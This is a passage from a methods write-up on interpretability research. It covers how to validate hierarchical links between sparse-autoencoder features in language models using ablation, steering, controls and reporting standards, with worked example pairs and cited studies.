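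| Intervention | Expected result | Result that counts against the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate "animal" in prompts about dogs and cats | Shared answers get worse for both, and specific answers change little | All answers get equally worse, or shared answers get no worse than with a control feature |
| Ablate "animal" in prompts about chairs | Little changes | Answers get as much worse as for dogs |
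| Ablate "dog" in prompts about dogs | "Bark" gets less likely, and "breathe" changes little | "Breathe" gets less likely by as much as when "animal" is ablated |
| Strengthen "animal" in neutral prompts | Many kinds of animal become more likely | Only dogs do, or the text breaks down first |
| Replace "animal" with "plant" in prompts about dogs | Shared answers change to fit plants | Random directions work equally well |

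The main score should be how much more ablating a feature raises the model's prediction loss on shared answers than on specific ones, minus the same difference for a matched control. Suppose ablating "animal" raises the loss by 0.30 on shared answers and 0.05 on specific ones, while ablating the control raises it by 0.06 and 0.05. The score is (0.30 − 0.05) − (0.06 − 0.05) = 0.24. If ablating the dense feature from pair C raised the loss by 0.80 and 0.78, it would score only 0.01 against the same control. A test that measured only the total rise in loss would rank the dense feature above "animal".

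Ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the hierarchy. With hard absorption, "animal" is already inactive on dog tokens, so there is nothing to subtract. The researcher should then remove the "animal" direction from the contribution of "dog", as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Other features may also compensate for the missing parent. A direction taken from a probe may have little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to more influential directions improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while largely preserving their ability to detect the concept.

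According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering one concept can also change the probability of others whose representations overlap with it. Strengthening the parent "animal" might make "farm" more likely, for instance, although a farm is not an animal. The comparison should therefore include related concepts that aren't children, as well as unrelated ones.

### Evidence from existing interventions

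Sakata and colleagues' experiments come closest to directly testing whether models use hierarchies, although they start from known hierarchies and don't use SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, they changed the model's preferred parent in 56% of cases using the directions they had derived, compared with 0.14% using random directions of the same size. They also tested whether changing only the direct parent has the right effect on higher levels. For example, changing a city's country from Japan to China should leave its region as "Eastern Asia", but changing the country to France should change the region too. The edits produced some of these effects, but success varied between domains and models.

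In *HiPACE*, adding a parent direction made a small language model favour the correct parent category more strongly. Reversing the direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had almost none. But adding a child direction shifted the model's preference by exactly the same amount, 0.0523. The effect therefore belongs to the whole family of directions, and there is no evidence that the parent has a separate role.

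Co-activation can also help find groups of features that affect the model's output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025; published at ACL 2026) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is". They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed features with a density above 1% and treated each connected group as a component.

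The components were tested by turning off the ones for what the prompt asked about and strengthening others. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of China, turning off "China" and strengthening "Nigeria" should make the model answer "Abuja". The table shows how often such edits worked.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
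| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature reduced the success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. This is good evidence that co-active features can work together. But Deng and colleagues chose the components partly by hand and partly because ablating them had large or sensible effects, so the success rates don't show how often a typical co-activation link matters.

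These links also aren't parent-child relationships. Correlation has no direction, and the arrows in the graph only follow the order of the layers. "China" and "capital city" combine to give an answer, but neither is a kind of the other. The researchers also tried a task on animal taxonomy, which would have been closer to a test of hierarchy, but Gemma 2 2B wasn't accurate enough at it. They excluded dense features, which are the most troublesome candidates for parents, after finding that ablating them made the output incoherent.

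### A label may not describe the effect

The expected results of a causal test depend on the features' labels, which people usually derive from the inputs that activate each feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that these labels may not describe what the features do when steered. They steered single features, several features together, and random directions, at varying strengths.

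One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Steering it with a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers containing such a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share in which the model spoke as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained coherent, and its vocabulary was almost as varied as before. Steering a similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B produced a contemplative, philosophical voice, but only 12 of 96 answers avoided heavy repetition, so this result is less convincing.

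For a hierarchy, this means "animal" could accurately describe when a parent fires but poorly predict what strengthening it does. Ablation is a safer first test than strong steering because it removes only what the feature was already contributing. Researchers who do steer should try several strengths and check that the text stays coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard checks for loops and very short answers detected no breakdown in some cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

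They also found that features can compensate for one another. Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen3 at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three at that strength turned 7 of 72 answers into templates filled with meaningless codes. Random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features never did. If ablating a parent has no effect, researchers should therefore also try ablating it together with its near-duplicates.

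### Rejecting false candidates is not enough

Even a test that rejects every false candidate may accept features that don't do what people claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with SAEs on four layers of two small language models. The study labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features.

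The researchers then ablated accepted features on separate text to test whether this worsened predictions of the labelled token significantly more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar firing rates and activation strengths. So a strong association is useful evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the accepted features failed the causal test.

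Some of those failures may come from the test itself. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions that the researchers had built to affect the labelled token. It supported 40% of the SAE features and none of the controls. If real effects are as easy to detect as the artificial ones, the earlier formula gives a true share of 0.40/0.90, or 44%. In the larger model, the artificial directions often didn't work as intended, so a failure there is harder to interpret. Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the 405 features, and 70% passed at least one of the two interventions.

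The study concerns labels of single features, but the same problem arises for links. A test that rejects random parents isn't trivial, but the parents it accepts may still lack the claimed meaning or effect.

It also shows why firings should come from many documents. Of the 600 features originally selected, 118 had the label "send", as in "Townsend". All 140 occurrences of that token in the text used for labelling came from one article, and the token never appeared in the text used for ablation.

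### Where the five pairs stop

| Pair | Where it stops | What the verdict needs beyond firing counts |
|---|---|---|
| A: dog, animal | Passes coverage, significance and asymmetry | Types of text, other features' counts, judges, new SAEs and interventions |
| B: dog, almost always active feature | Coverage | Nothing |
| C: dog, dense feature without clear meaning | Meaning, or earlier at improvement | Examples and density-matched controls |
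| D: near-duplicates | Asymmetry | Nothing, to reject the link |
| E: two very rare features | Significance | More text, and a record of the documents |

Pair B stops at once, because its certainty factor is 0.

Pair E passes the coverage test and has a tiny p-value, but it does not pass the significance test because three firings, possibly from one document, are too few to establish its confidence. The link is therefore undecided rather than false. The child fires about three times per million tokens, so roughly 10 million tokens should give the 29 firings needed to show a confidence above 0.9, if the parent fires on all of them and they come from separate documents. But if the confidence from parent to child stayed at 0.75, the pair would fail the asymmetry test.

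The near-duplicates in pair D have enough data and probably fire together in every type of text. But the confidence from parent to child is 0.905, so neither feature is clearly broader. Before merging them, a researcher should check that their examples and directions also match.

Pair C passes the coverage, significance and asymmetry tests. It may fail the improvement test if "animal" predicts the dense feature equally well, but that only moves the problem to the link between "animal" and the dense feature. Rejecting that link requires evidence about meaning, such as a judge being unable to find a rule that predicts where the dense feature fires. A judge should be able to find such a rule for a "noun" feature with the same counts. The "noun" feature's direction should be compared with those of other features that fire on 20% of tokens, since probes tend to give dense parents low scores.

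Pair A is the only pair with a good chance of passing every test, but its counts can't show that it would. Its confidence is estimated precisely, with a lower limit of about 0.97 if the tokens are independent, and "dog" accounts for only 5% of the tokens on which "animal" fires. For the context test, researchers should divide the corpus by source or format, such as news, fiction and code, because dividing it by topic could hide a correct link. Even if pair A passed the meaning test, the interventions would still be needed to show that the model uses the relation.

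### Objections to strict filters

Strict filters will miss true links hidden by absorption, so a missing link should count as unsupported, not as evidence that the two concepts are unrelated. Pairs with moderate confidence, high lift and similar directions could go on a separate list for causal testing. Comparing SAEs with different L0s also helps, as does checking whether the parent had a positive score before the SAE selected which features to keep.

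A relation can sometimes be recovered despite absorption. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues inferred a graph from a trained SAE and used it to return some of the absorbed content from children to their parents. This resolved 71% of 15,306 known cases of absorption. All of these cases involved first letters, so the rate for other concepts could be different.

Another objection is that general parents should fire often. The sequence allows for this, since it sets no limit on density, number of children or lift. A parent that fires on 20% of tokens can still reach the highest possible certainty factor. It needs more data, because it is more likely to cover a child by chance, and it must outperform other features of the same density. These requirements seem reasonable, given that only 3% of links to very general parents passed the rule test described earlier.

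A rough map may also be enough for browsing. If a wrong link wastes only a few seconds of someone's time, judges, new SAEs and interventions aren't worth the effort. Coverage, significance and asymmetry would be enough, and all three take little compute. The links should then be labeled something like "often active together" instead of "parent", so that nobody later uses them for naming or steering without further checks.

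### What to report with a hierarchy

A paper that presents a hierarchy should say whether its links stand for inclusion, is-a relations or relations the model uses. It should also report:

- the corpus, what counts as one input, and the cutoff for firing
- all four counts for every link, including links removed by transitive reduction, and the number of documents behind each
- how many pairs the researchers searched, and how many remained after each test
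- the density of the parents, with separate pass rates for rare and dense ones
- how often judges accepted matched controls and known true links, and how the researchers chose the examples
- the share of links that recurred on new text and with other training seeds
- for interventions, the strengths used, the results for controls, and how the researchers checked that the text was coherent

Researchers should also say which thresholds they fixed in advance and what they changed later. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists seven changes made after its first run with matched controls. That run had supported 46% of features and 7% of controls. This disclosure lets readers see that the share of features supported barely changed, while the share of controls supported fell to 0.5%, partly because the new analysis used stricter controls.
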